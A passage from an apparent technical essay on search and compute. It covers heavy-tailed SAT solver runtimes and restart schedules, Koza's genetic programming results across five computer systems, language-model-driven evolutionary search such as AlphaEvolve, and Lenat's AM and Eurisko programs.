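A solver would have to come up with such definitions itself, and there are too many possible definitions to try them all. Some modern solvers go a little beyond resolution. The winner of the 2023 SAT competition added new variables where they reduced the number of clauses, and the 2026 winner looked for interchangeable parts of a problem, such as the pigeons in the pigeonhole problem. Haken's result therefore limits plain clause learning, but not every technique in a current solver.

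### One problem, 10,000 runs

Extra time can also fail to help because of the solver's own early choices. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, isolated this effect by running the same program on the same problem up to 10,000 times. They modified backtracking solvers of the day, including Satz and Relsat, to pick at random when several choices looked about equally good, instead of following a fixed rule. Each run could still search every possibility and would always reach the right answer eventually, but the search order differed between runs.

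One problem was to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which every row and column contains each symbol once, with 30% of the cells already filled. Half the runs backtracked at most once, but one in 200 was still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The average did not stabilize as the number of runs grew, because occasional extremely long runs kept raising it. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5% hadn't finished after a million.

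Gomes and colleagues modelled these results with a heavy-tailed distribution. If T is the running time, then for large t

P(T > t) ~ C · t^(−a)

where C and a are positive constants, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. In a bell curve, the chance of an extreme value shrinks exponentially. Here it shrinks only as a power of t. If a is below 2, the variance is infinite, and if a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too.

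A random walk behaves this way. A walker tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, and continues until returning to the start. Half of all walks last two steps, but about 1% take more than 5,000 steps and 0.1% more than 200,000. The exponent a is 0.5, so the average length is infinite.

Gomes and colleagues estimated the exponents from roughly the slowest 30% of runs, accounting for runs they had stopped at a limit, usually a million backtracks. The last column below comes from the formula, in which doubling t multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−a).

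| Problem | Exponent a | Fewer failures after doubling the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Latin square, order 11, 30% filled | 0.466 | 28% |
| Latin square, order 15, 30% filled | 0.319 | 20% |
| Latin square, order 15, 40% filled | 0.153 | 10% |
| School timetabling | 0.219 | 14% |
| Logistics planning (Satz) | 0.360 | 22% |
| Logistics planning (Relsat) | 0.670 | 37% |
| Register allocation | 0.102 | 7% |

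All the exponents are below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean. The search space is finite, so the tail must end somewhere, but usually far beyond any practical time limit. Relsat, which learned some clauses from its conflicts, had a lighter tail than Satz on the same planning problem.

Some easy problems showed no heavy tail, and neither did a local search program on the logistics problem. Gomes and colleagues also found no heavy tails on problems without a solution. A proof that no solution exists has to rule out every possibility, so a lucky early choice saves much less time.

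### Restarts and parallel runs

With a = 0.5 and C = 1, a run lasts longer than t steps with probability t^(−0.5), for t of at least 1. A single run with a budget of 10,000 steps fails 1% of the time. Doubling the budget lowers the failure rate only to 0.7%, and halving the rate takes four times the budget.

Restarting from scratch every 4 steps works far better. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 4^(−0.5), or one half, so the solver needs two attempts on average. These take an average of 6 steps in total rather than 8, because a successful attempt often finishes early. The original budget of 10,000 steps allows 2,500 attempts, and the probability that they all fail is 1 in 2^2500.

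Running four copies in parallel also makes the mean running time finite. The probability that all four are still running after t steps is (t^(−0.5))^4, or t^(−2), so on average the first one finishes after 2 steps, for a total of 8 steps of computing. Two copies wouldn't be enough, because the probability that both are still running is t^(−1), which still gives an infinite mean.

Real problems behave similarly, if less neatly. Gomes and colleagues tried different cutoffs for Satz on the logistics problem.

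| Backtracks before each restart | Attempts that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

An attempt allowed 128,000 backtracks succeeds 35 times as often as one allowed 16, but can take 8,000 times as long. The shortest attempts are wasteful too, because they almost never get far enough to find a solution.

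With restarts at a good cutoff, this problem took 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original Satz. A circuit-design problem that Satz couldn't solve in 24 hours took 165 seconds on average. On a block-stacking problem with no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts because they exclude the time spent finding a good cutoff.

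### Choosing a cutoff in advance

In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out what to do when nobody knows the right cutoff. If the distribution of running times is known, they showed, the best plan is to restart at one fixed interval. If it isn't, they recommended attempts of these lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the solver has completed two attempts of one length, it makes an attempt twice as long. The first 15 attempts are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 steps, a quarter of the total. If attempts of length 4 work best, the solver has wasted only three quarters of its steps, even though it didn't know the best length in advance. By the time it finishes its first attempt of length 1,024, it has divided its steps equally among 11 lengths.

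Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a restart schedule that does not require knowing the best fixed cutoff. They proved that its expected running time is at most the best cutoff's expected time multiplied by a factor proportional to the logarithm of that time. Without information about the problem, no other schedule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. One can also choose each cutoff t at random, with probability proportional to 1/t².

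Gomes and colleagues found that, in practice, the sequence often took too long to reach useful lengths. Someone who has solved similar problems can usually guess a better starting point.

### Portfolios

A portfolio of different solvers can run on a single processor if the solvers take turns. Ten solvers that share the processor equally will finish the problem in at most ten times the time the fastest would need alone. That slowdown is small if the other solvers could take thousands of times longer, and nobody has to predict which solver will be fastest. The strategy schedules in Vampire and E use the same idea.

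Variety in the solvers' methods matters as much as the number of solvers. Running copies of one solver with different random choices protects against an unlucky search order, but all the copies will fail if their shared method can't handle the problem.

### Backdoor variables

An early mistake can produce a heavy tail if the time needed to search the resulting dead end grows exponentially with its depth. If a dead end at least d levels deep occurs with probability 1/2^d, and searching one d levels deep takes 4^d steps, then a run lasts at least 4^d steps with probability 1/2^d. Neither assumption is unusual on its own. Since 1/2^d equals (4^d)^(−0.5), together they give the exponent of 0.5 used above.

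Williams, Gomes and Selman, in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, proposed a reason why some runs avoid these dead ends. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given the right values, let a fast simplification routine solve the rest of the problem. With a strong backdoor, the routine can do this whatever values the variables take, so it also works when the problem has no solution.

Williams and colleagues looked for backdoors by recording how few variables a randomised version of Satz had to set before simplification found a solution. They found small backdoors in all five problems they reported. A logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12, and a circuit-design problem with 8,704 variables had one of 53.

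Twelve variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, but a solver first has to find the right variables. There are about 10^37 ways to choose 12 from 6,783, so it needs a good rule for choosing them. If each of the 12 choices has a two-in-three chance of picking a backdoor variable and giving it the right value, about one attempt in 130 gets them all right. A solver that restarts can practically make that many attempts, whereas a single run may spend an exponential amount of time on the consequences of its first mistake.

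Williams and colleagues proved that an idealised solver's running times have a tail at least as heavy as the power law if the backdoor is small enough and the solver picks its variables with a fixed chance of success. Under similar conditions, restarts reduce the running time to a fixed power of the problem's size. But the five problems are a small sample, and all of them had solutions, so they are better evidence that small backdoors exist than that they cause most heavy tails.

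### What changed with clause learning

Li and colleagues report that researchers no longer consider heavy tails a valid explanation for restarts in clause-learning solvers. The calculations above assume that each attempt starts afresh, but a modern solver keeps its learned clauses when it restarts, and usually its activity scores and the last value of each variable. It may therefore return to almost the same place. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) reports that CaDiCaL was apparently the first such solver to reset the saved values from time to time, which makes its attempts more varied.

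In *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, Biere and Fröhlich found that very frequent restarts helped most on unsatisfiable problems, where Gomes and colleagues had found no heavy tails. Biere and Fröhlich ran the solver Lingeling on 300 problems from the 2014 competition, with 1,000 seconds for each. When it restarted after every 8 conflicts, it solved 49 satisfiable problems and showed that 90 others were unsatisfiable. With 256 conflicts between restarts, the figures were 83 and 85. Frequent restarts likely help on unsatisfiable problems in part because they lead the solver to learn more useful clauses.

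The best version with Luby's sequence solved 168 problems, as many as the best fixed interval. Problems based on a cryptographic hash function needed longer intervals. Lingeling solved none of them with restarts every 8 conflicts and 13 with restarts every 256. But even 256 conflicts is a short attempt, and Biere and Fröhlich didn't test a version without restarts, so we can learn little from these results about how much restarts help overall.

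Krüger and colleagues found that clause-learning solvers still have very unpredictable running times. They recorded every clause that the solver Glucose 4.1 learned while solving a problem, added a random 1% of those clauses to the original problem and solved it again. They did this 5,000 times for each of 53 problems, using more than 16 years of processor time. The original problems had taken at most 95 minutes each, but some of the new versions took more than ten days. On 21 of the 53 problems, the added clauses made the solver slower on average.

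These running times fit a mixture of Weibull distributions, which can have long tails but always have a finite mean and variance. The tails are therefore less extreme than in the earlier experiments, where the mean was infinite. Long tails may be enough to make restarts useful, since *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help with every long-tailed distribution. The experiment varied the added clauses as well as the solver's path, so its distributions aren't directly comparable with those from 2000.

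Li and colleagues also give a proof that supports the older account. They constructed satisfiable problems with a small backdoor and considered a clause-learning solver that sets variables to true or false at random. If the backdoor has 1,024 possible settings, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right one. A solver that restarts can keep trying and finishes quickly, while one that can't will almost certainly make a wrong choice early on and then need exponential time to prove it wrong. The problems are artificial, and the solver in the proof chooses when to restart better than a real one could.

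### Short attempts or one long run

A solver should restart when a fresh attempt is more likely to finish soon than the current one. In the worked example, a run that has lasted 10,000 steps has a 0.02% chance of finishing in the next four steps, compared with 50% for a new run. Many short attempts use compute better than one long attempt when a few early choices decide the outcome and the attempts differ in those choices. This applies to many satisfiable problems and to proofs that are short but hard to find.

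A long run is better than restarting when the solver can build on its earlier work. To show that a problem has no solution, a solver may have to rule out a vast number of cases, and starting again would throw away that work. Cube-and-conquer divides such work among processors without repeating it. A long run is also necessary when even the luckiest attempt takes a long time, as the failure of the 4-backtrack cutoff shows. Clause-learning solvers combine the two approaches by restarting often and keeping the clauses they learn.

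Plain clause learning fails on pigeonhole problems with enough holes, whether it makes one long run or many short ones. The compute is better used on a method that can introduce new variables or exploit symmetry. For an unfamiliar problem, one can split the compute equally between a single long run and short, varied attempts. This takes at most twice as long as the better of the two would take alone.

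## Genetic programming and Koza's record across five increases in computer power

Genetic programming starts with a population of random computer programs, uses a fitness function to measure how well each one does a task, and makes new programs by copying, combining and altering the better ones. John Koza developed the method at Stanford from the late 1980s, building on earlier work by others, and recorded what his group achieved on each of its computers. Genetic programming is still generic search, because the rules for making and judging programs stay fixed as the population changes.

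### Breeding a formula

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page from Koza's company, works through a small problem. The goal is to find a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Programs can use x, numbers and the four arithmetic operations. Each program is a tree, so x + 1 has the plus sign at the top and x and 1 on branches below it. The fitness function measures the area between a program's curve and the target curve, so a perfect score is zero.

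The run starts with four random programs:

| Program | Error |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.67 |
| x · x + 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 1.7 |
| x | 2.67 |

It then produces the next generation.

1. Selection. The algorithm picks parents at random, with better odds for programs with smaller errors. Here it picks the first program twice and the last one not at all. Weak programs still have some chance, in case they contain a useful part.
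2. Reproduction. It copies x + 1 unchanged.
3. Mutation. It replaces the 2 in 2 + 0 with a new random piece, x ÷ x, which equals 1. The error falls from 1.7 to 1.0.
4. Crossover. It takes the branch x + 1 from the first program and swaps it with one x in the second. One child is just x. The other is (x + 1) · x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1, so the run has succeeded.

The example is contrived, according to the page. Real populations contain thousands or millions of programs, and a run usually lasts many generations. About 90% of the operations are crossovers and about 1% are mutations.

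### Koza's effort measure

Because a run depends on chance, it may fail where another would succeed. Koza therefore asked how many programs one would have to test to be almost certain of a solution. If a share P of runs succeed by generation i, then R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − P)^R. To succeed with probability z, one needs enough runs to bring this down to 1 − z. Solving for R and multiplying by the number of programs tested in each run gives

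I = M · (i + 1) · ⌈ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P)⌉

where M is the size of the population, the random starting population is generation 0, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a population of 500 solves the problem by generation 50 in 20% of runs, and we want a 99% chance of success. The fraction is 20.6, so 21 runs are necessary. Each run tests 500 × 51 programs, for a total of 535,500.

Koza's "computational effort" is the lowest total for any stopping point. Suppose 8% of the same runs have succeeded by generation 10. Then 56 runs of 11 generations are enough, and they test only 308,000 programs, so stopping early and starting again is better. The same calculation is used to choose a restart cutoff for a SAT solver. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, apply it to training neural networks and other learned models. They found that one training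 run is enough for a modest accuracy target, but many short runs are needed for a target near a model's limit.

*An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming* (Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues, 2011) measured computational effort on four standard test problems, using 100,000 runs for each of three of them and 5,000 for the fourth.

| Problem | Successful runs | Computational effort |
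|---|---|---|
| Select one of four inputs | 95.6% | 24,000 |
| Fit x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 29.5% | 117,000 |
| Steer an ant along a trail of food | 13.2% | 490,000 |
| Tell whether an even number of four inputs are on | 6.1% | 14,800,000 |

Researchers usually estimate the effort from about 50 runs, which is too few. For the ant problem, estimates from 50 runs mostly fell between zero and 1.5 million. Even with 500 runs, they ranged from about 300,000 to 700,000, so a twofold difference in published effort between two methods may be due to chance. Fernández Barrero (2011), in *Reliability of performance measures in tree-based Genetic Programming*, concluded that researchers should stop using the measure and report simpler ones, such as the success rate.

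*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) gives a small measurement of how the work grows with the size of the problem. Evolution took 242 generations with two variables, about 2,670 with ten and 10,580 with 20. Correct programs became about 620 times rarer between two and 20 variables, but the number of generations rose only 44-fold, so the search slowed much less than random sampling would have. Doubling the variables from ten to 20 roughly quadrupled the number of generations. If each generation takes the same time and this trend continues, ten times the compute allows about three times as many variables. Changing the set of program statements had an even larger effect, raising the number of generations for two variables more than 100-fold, to 30,101.

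### What counts as human-competitive

Small test problems don't show whether the method is useful, so Koza compared its results with the work of people. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, calls a result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

- It matches a past patent, improves on a patented invention or would qualify for a patent today.
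- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, even though a machine produced it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people had solved better and better over time.
- It equals or beats something that experts considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
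- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Koza lists 76 such results, in fields from antenna design to software repair. An earlier abstract, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, counted 36. Some of the criteria are generous. The list includes a circuit that George Campbell had patented in 1917 and a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup.

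That circuit is still impressive because nobody gave the program Campbell's design. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit from a single wire, and a simulator calculated how the finished circuit would behave. The best circuit in the first, random generation had one working part, a capacitor. The best at the end was a ladder of seven capacitors and seven inductors, which infringed Campbell's patent.

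Koza also looked at six patented circuits and six patented lens systems whose functions genetic programming had reproduced. In each group, one of the six results infringed the original patent, and the other five met the same requirements in a different way. This is good evidence that the search wasn't just recovering designs that people had built into it.

A Popular Science profile of Koza describes one of the lens runs, which designed a wide-angle eyepiece for telescopes. The run began with 75,000 random designs and took 295 generations. If the population stayed the same size, the simulator tested about 22 million designs. The final eyepiece had a field of view of about 65 degrees, compared with 55 for the patented design it was meant to match.

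### Five machines and 28 results

Koza's own group produced 28 human-competitive results between 1987 and 2002. The table shows which of its five computer systems produced them.

| Computer system | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
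| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Twentieth-century patented inventions |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits including their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Inventions patented after 2000 |

The group then ran the largest machine for 28.8 days instead of the usual 3.4. Koza counts this as another 9.3-fold increase and puts the overall growth in compute at 130,660-fold. By his own figures, the longer run is only about an 8.5-fold increase, which would make the total nearer 118,000, but the difference hardly matters.

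The long runs produced two inventions, which the group patented together. Both concerned controllers, which keep a machine or industrial process at a target, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. One was a better set of rules for tuning a standard type of controller, and the other was a group of three new designs that outperformed it. Koza saw the results progress from toy problems to new inventions over five roughly tenfold increases in computing power, and concluded that genetic programming could take advantage of faster computers.

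### How much the faster machines explain

The early machines were too slow for the later results. Each run that reproduced one of the post-2000 circuits took 80 hours on the 1,000-processor machine, or about 10^17 processor cycles. The LISP machine would have needed about 127 years to run the same number of cycles.

It is harder to tell how much of the progress came from compute. The number of results didn't rise steadily from one machine to the next, but the machines were also in use for different lengths of time. Counting both the first and last year of each period, they averaged 0, 0.5, 2, 0.7 and 4 results a year. Between the transputers and the Pentiums, the yearly rate rose eightfold while speed rose about 1,500-fold, so by this measure compute helped, but with sharply diminishing returns.

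Koza could fairly reply that the later results were more substantial, but nobody has a scale for comparing them, and a patent from 2001 isn't necessarily harder to reproduce than one from 1917. The criteria also require a lot of judgement, and Koza compiled the list and led the group that produced more than a third of the results on it.

The group changed its methods as well as its machines. In 1996 it began evolving instructions for building circuits, and it let evolved designs reuse their own parts. Later runs produced general designs whose values could be adjusted to solve a whole family of problems. The group presumably also chose problems that its machines could finish in a practical amount of time, since a job that takes 80 hours on one computer could take a century on a much slower one.

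A controlled experiment would have run the 1994 program on the 2000 machine and given both machines the same problems, as the Time Leap Challenge did for SAT solvers. The 28.8-day runs come closest to this, because the machine stayed the same and only the running time increased. But a successful long run doesn't show that a shorter one would have failed.

Koza claimed only that results were "broadly correlated" with available computing power. He pointed out that research groups use different chips, operating systems and software, and that the useful work done per processor cycle varies a good deal between machines. He also noted that, for most of the 76 results, simulators used most of the computer time. Faster machines therefore helped mainly by testing more candidates.

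Koza predicted an "increasing flow" of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones. If computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after ten years and well under a minute after 20.

### The Humies and later tests

Since 2004, the annual Humies competition has given prizes for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary computing. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) lists the 42 winners up to 2013. Genetic programming was used in 22 of them, and another 15 used genetic algorithms, which usually adjust a fixed set of values instead of building a program.

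Ten of the 22 genetic programming winners came in the first two years and only 12 in the next eight. This doesn't support Koza's prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because a competition gives out a limited number of prizes however many good entries it receives. The results suggest that patents had become less central. Of the 42 winners, 29 met the criterion for a publishable scientific result and ten met the one for patents. Entrants still proposed which criteria they met, although judges now chose the winners. Two of the people who wrote the analysis had won eight awards between them, and one of them had also been a judge.

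The 2008 gold medallist, *Genetic Programming for Finite Algebras* (Spector, Clark and colleagues, 2008), is one of the clearest cases because it compared genetic programming with other ways of solving the same problem. It dealt with operations on three or four elements, each operation defined by a small multiplication table. One task was to find an expression, built only from the given operation, that equals x when x and y differ and z when they are the same. With three elements, there are only 27 combinations of x, y and z to check, so the fitness function is quick and exact.

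Exhaustive search took far too long to find such expressions. A method based on a recent theorem was fast, but its expressions often contained millions of operations. Genetic programming was several orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive search, and its expressions were several orders of magnitude shorter than those from the theorem. This shows that genetic programming can outperform exhaustive search, which a record of results on faster and faster machines can't show by itself.

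Researchers also test genetic programming on exercises like those in introductory programming courses. It has to write a program from sample inputs and outputs. Language models now write such programs from a short description. They have a large advantage because they have learned from a huge amount of code, while genetic programming usually starts from random programs.

### Why very long runs slow down

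William Langdon has run genetic programming for far longer than usual to test whether a run keeps improving as long as it continues, as one might expect if faster machines help. Short runs are a poor guide to what happens later. For example, an earlier researcher found that conclusions from the first 100 generations didn't always hold at 3,000.

Without a limit on size, programs tend to grow much larger than their task requires, a problem known as bloat. Langdon's experiments suggest that changes deep inside a large program often have no visible effect. For example, crossover can replace x + 5 in 0 · (x + 5) with any other expression and the result is still zero. Most operations hide changes less completely, but a deep change must pass through many of them. If each level of the tree passes a change upwards 90% of the time, a change 100 levels down reaches the top about once in 38,000 attempts.

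In a very large tree, most crossover points are far from the top, so many children behave exactly like their parents and testing them provides no new information. A faster computer tests more of these children, but a growing share of its work is wasted. Limiting the size of programs helps, although it also limits what they can do.

### Language models as the source of changes

The most successful recent systems keep Koza's cycle of variation and selection but replace random crossover and mutation with a language model. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, prompted a language model to improve one function inside a fixed program, ran each new version and kept the best. One result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, up from the previous record of 496.

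Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general successor, which can change whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and shows them to a language model.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
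4. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the new program, and adds it to the database if it is correct and ranks highly.

To keep one early success from taking over, the database can hold several separate populations. It can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some score lower than others.

Crossover moves pieces of code around without regard to what they do. A language model can recognise what a piece of code is for, so more of its changes should be worth testing. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the models "mutation operators" that bring knowledge of the subject, and says they modify working code more reliably than they write new code. AlphaGo's policy network similarly suggested moves in Go. The language model doesn't learn during the run, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*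 (2026) points out. That work used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to look for large grids of ones and zeros that avoid certain patterns.

AlphaEvolve improved the software that assigns work to Google's servers, which saved 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%, according to Google figures that Garattoni reports in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos*. These percentages are small, but at Google's scale they are worth a lot of money.

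Others are mathematical. A Ramsey number such as R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either three people who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers to one another. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that AlphaEvolve raised the known lower limits for five such numbers by one each, including R(3,13) from 60 to 61. Mathematicians had long worked on these limits, so even a gain of one is a real result.

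*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) and *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) together cite about a dozen related systems, most from 2026. CORAL and SwarmResearch use several agents at once. EvoX's full title includes the term "meta-evolution", which suggests that it evolves part of the search procedure as well as the programs.

Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (August 2026) described an agent built on the language model Claude that repeatedly rewrote a program for packing circles into a square. For 27 circles, it increased the best known sum of the radii by 0.023%, from 2.68535 to 2.68598. Cognizant was reporting on its own work, but anyone can check the arrangement with a short program.

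These systems don't show how much genetic programming gains from compute. A call to a language model takes far more calculation than a crossover, so they can test fewer candidates than Koza's lens run did. The compute used to train the model also goes uncounted, as it does with learned evaluation in chess and Go. Measuring the gain would require keeping the model and evaluator fixed and varying only the number of proposals. Cost is already a concern, and *FrugalEvo* (2026) focuses on reducing it.

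The latest work adds formal proof as a stricter test. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) presents teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that some operations became up to 290 times more efficient, and that the agents proved the new algorithms correct in Lean. A proof covers every case in the statement it proves, including cases that a simulator or a set of test cases might miss.

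## Eurisko and what it did with its computing time

Douglas Lenat wanted a program that would improve its own rules, which genetic programming does not do. He conceived Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program AM had stopped making discoveries, and worked on it for the next six years.

### AM

AM, the program described in Lenat's doctoral thesis *AM* (1976), looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. It started with 250 heuristics and 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and deleting an item. Each concept had about 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots began empty. AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and applied the relevant heuristics. Filling in a slot often produced a new concept, which came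 with more empty slots.

One heuristic, for any operation whose results can be ranked, is to look at the cases with extreme results. If the operation lists a number's divisors and the lists are ranked by length, the extreme cases are prime numbers, which have only two divisors, and numbers with unusually many, and AM investigated both.

AM started with sets and went on to whole numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it rediscovered hundreds of concepts and theorems in about an hour. It found nothing new to mathematics purely on its own. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of its new concepts were useful. Lenat's first explanation was that AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had reached and had no way to write them.

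### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat gave the fullest account of the later program in *EURISKO* (1983). Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a frame with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a game about space battles, listed the categories it belonged to and pointed to another unit with its chances of hitting a target. It also had a Worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which started at 500 and fell to 100 as ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles. A separate rating of how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own work fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko tried without success to draw analogies between energy guns and other weapons.

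The program ran as three nested loops:

1. Choose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stay with it for minutes or, rarely, days.
2. Choose the highest-rated task on that topic's agenda.
3. Choose a relevant heuristic and run it, which was supposed to take about a minute.

After each step it recorded the time used and the results, and a failed task usually went back on the agenda.

Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that could generalise or combine concepts could do the same to other heuristics. For example, one heuristic recommended generalising anything that had succeeded many times. A heuristic called H12 had such a record, so Eurisko made a looser copy of it. Before running H12 in full, Eurisko quickly checked that several conditions all held. The copy needed only one of them to hold, so it passed the check much more often, but it was relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko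 deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only some of the time until it could judge from their records which to keep, and it kept two.

Eurisko's heuristics also included generic methods, such as generate-and-test and hill climbing, which moves step by step to better candidates. Few of them ever produced anything useful, and their ratings fell. Lenat concluded that writing a specific heuristic for each new situation was usually more efficient. That was reasonable on his machine, but generic methods need a great many trials, and at about a minute per rule the machine was too slow to run that many.

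### Thirteen hundred hours of fleet design

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 design features with roughly ten options each, so there are something like 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet can have up to 100 of them. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, and he supplied a first fleet of 20 large ships. From there Eurisko worked in a cycle:

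1. It altered the fleet and rejected any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between the new fleet and another one.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that obeyed one and broke the others, and simulated more battles.
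5. It used the surviving rules to choose the next alterations.

The changes were random at first, but Eurisko soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships was best, and most other players brought similar fleets. In a typical battle, such a fleet sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

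Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat says that a general heuristic from the first year, which favoured designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led Eurisko to a ship that mattered in the second year. This is the best evidence that a heuristic Eurisko wrote was useful in a new situation, though it is a single case and Lenat chose it.

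By 1982 this work had taken 1,300 hours of processor time on Xerox 1100 Lisp machines. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so Eurisko could have run 2,600 of the longest battles or 39,000 of the shortest if it had done nothing else. It must have run fewer, because it also spent time designing fleets and writing rules. Deep Blue could score 200 million chess positions a second, or 39,000 in about 0.2 milliseconds.

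With so few trials, a program has to choose them well. Lenat also simulated the evolution of animals and found that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics progressed quickly. He gave no figures and reported no such comparison for the fleets.

Lenat also took part in the search. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to about 108 reviews. Some of the mistakes he caught would have wasted what he called "inordinate amounts of time". He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The win is therefore not evidence of what 1,300 hours of computing could achieve without help. The 1981 runner-up's fleet resembled Eurisko's but was less extreme, which suggests that a person could also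 find similar designs.

Lenat didn't report how quickly the fleets improved. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few earlier ones, but that isn't a reliable measure, because sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. He did describe one run in which Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller. The program had split its games agenda in two, one part for Traveller fleet design and the other for all other games. The Traveller part grew shorter, and days later the program merged it back into the games agenda. If a program is going to run out of things to try, a faster computer only makes that happen sooner.

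### Chips and mathematics

Eurisko spent about ten times as many hours on designs for three-dimensional computer chips. It would put together a small device, calculate its behaviour, and check whether that behaviour matched any function it already had stored. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report some new designs and design rules from three experiments. The design Lenat described in most detail computes two logical functions at once. It appeared almost immediately after the team switched from systematic search to heuristics that favoured symmetry, so the long running time contributed little to it.

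About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. Faster computers make lower rates workable, which is a good argument that more compute could have helped Eurisko. The argument depends on the program being able to recognise an interesting device without asking an expert.

The mathematics runs began with about 200 concepts and took about 500 hours. Eurisko considered another thousand concepts, and 200 of them were interesting by its own ratings and a later human review. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, and seven were new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to search for a fast way to calculate an inverse function, even if the program would use it only once. Eurisko wrote it after finding that multiplying numbers was quick but listing all the ways to factor one was slow. The advice is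 sensible but applies to almost any calculation. Lenat reported "sadly" that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

| Task | Processor time | How Eurisko judged candidates | Results |
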